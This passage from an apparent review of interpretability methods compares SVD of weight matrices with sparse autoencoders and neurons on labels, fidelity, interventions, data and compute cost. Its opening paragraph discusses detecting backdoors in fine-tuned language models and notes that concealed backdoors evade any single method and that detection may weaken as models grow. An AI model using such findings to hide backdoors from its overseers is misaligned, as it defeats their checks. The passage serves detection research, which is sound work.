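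Comparing the two models' output probabilities on ordinary text, which requires no access to the weights, worked as well as any other method on backdoors that nobody had tried to hide. When the model's trainer had tried to conceal the backdoors, no single method found them all. Detecting backdoors from weights may also get harder as models grow. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) cites an earlier weights-only classifier whose score for ranking backdoored models above clean ones fell from 1.00 for models with 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 for models with 7 billion, where 0.5 is chance. An SVD works differently and may not decline in the same way, but the largest models in the SVD studies were also small by current standards.

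### Labels, fidelity, interventions, data and cost

Only the middle column of this table contains direct comparisons, and those involve neurons. The right-hand column lists results or claims about singular vectors from studies that report no SAE scores on the same tests.

| Count | Neurons measured against SAEs | Singular vectors, no SAE score |
|---|---|---|
| Readable labels | SAE ahead of all neurons and about level with the ten most active, with wide error margins (Ye and colleagues) | Coherent lists of concepts, partly because of the selection rule (*From Weights to Concepts*) |
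| Fidelity to the network | All neurons exact; SAE far ahead of the ten most active | All parts sum exactly to the matrix; little loss of accuracy when concepts replace one layer's vectors in CLIP |
| Effect of interventions | Both nearly always fail to change a chosen fact | In CLIP, a large gain on Waterbirds and small gains elsewhere; in one language model, steering restored 77% of the original score on hazardous biology (Zhong and Raghunathan) |
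| Need for data | Neurons come with the model; both need text for labels | None to compute the vectors; often some to label or use them |
| Computing cost | No timings | Orders of magnitude cheaper than training a proxy, by its developers' account (*SVD as a Fast Interpretability Method for Transformers*) |

Claims that a method is "data-free" usually apply only to the first step. The labels for CLIP need no images, but they need a list of concepts and a text encoder trained to match texts with images. The J-lens used 300 passages of ordinary text, and its refined version also used labelled tasks. The masks that Ahmad and colleagues learned for singular directions needed prompts for each task. But a few hundred passages are far less data than the billions of activation vectors used to train SAEs, and the passages don't have to contain the hidden behaviour.

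The claim that SVD takes less computation than training an SAE is plausible. A full SVD of one MLP matrix in GPT-2 small takes roughly 30 billion arithmetic operations. Bricken and colleagues trained their SAE on 8 billion activation vectors, and its dictionary of 4,096 entries needs about 25 million operations per vector. The total is 2 × 10¹⁷ operations, several million times as many as the SVD, even though their model was smaller than GPT-2 small. The difference matters less for popular models, because other groups have already trained and published SAEs for them, as Ye and colleagues' study illustrates. It matters more for new or newly fine-tuned models. The comparison also leaves out labelling, which can require running a language model on every direction, whichever method produced it.

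None of these studies tests a polytope method. The closest thing to such a test is Budd and colleagues' comparison of a TopK SAE with clustering on 100 artificial points. Existing benchmarks could test a polytope method on a real model, because each of Black and colleagues' clusters of spline codes can serve as a dictionary entry that is either on or off. A language model could describe the clusters, a classifier could use them for probing, and replacing each activation with its cluster's average would measure explained variance. Interventions would be harder to design, since moving an activation into another cluster changes every feature in which the two clusters differ.
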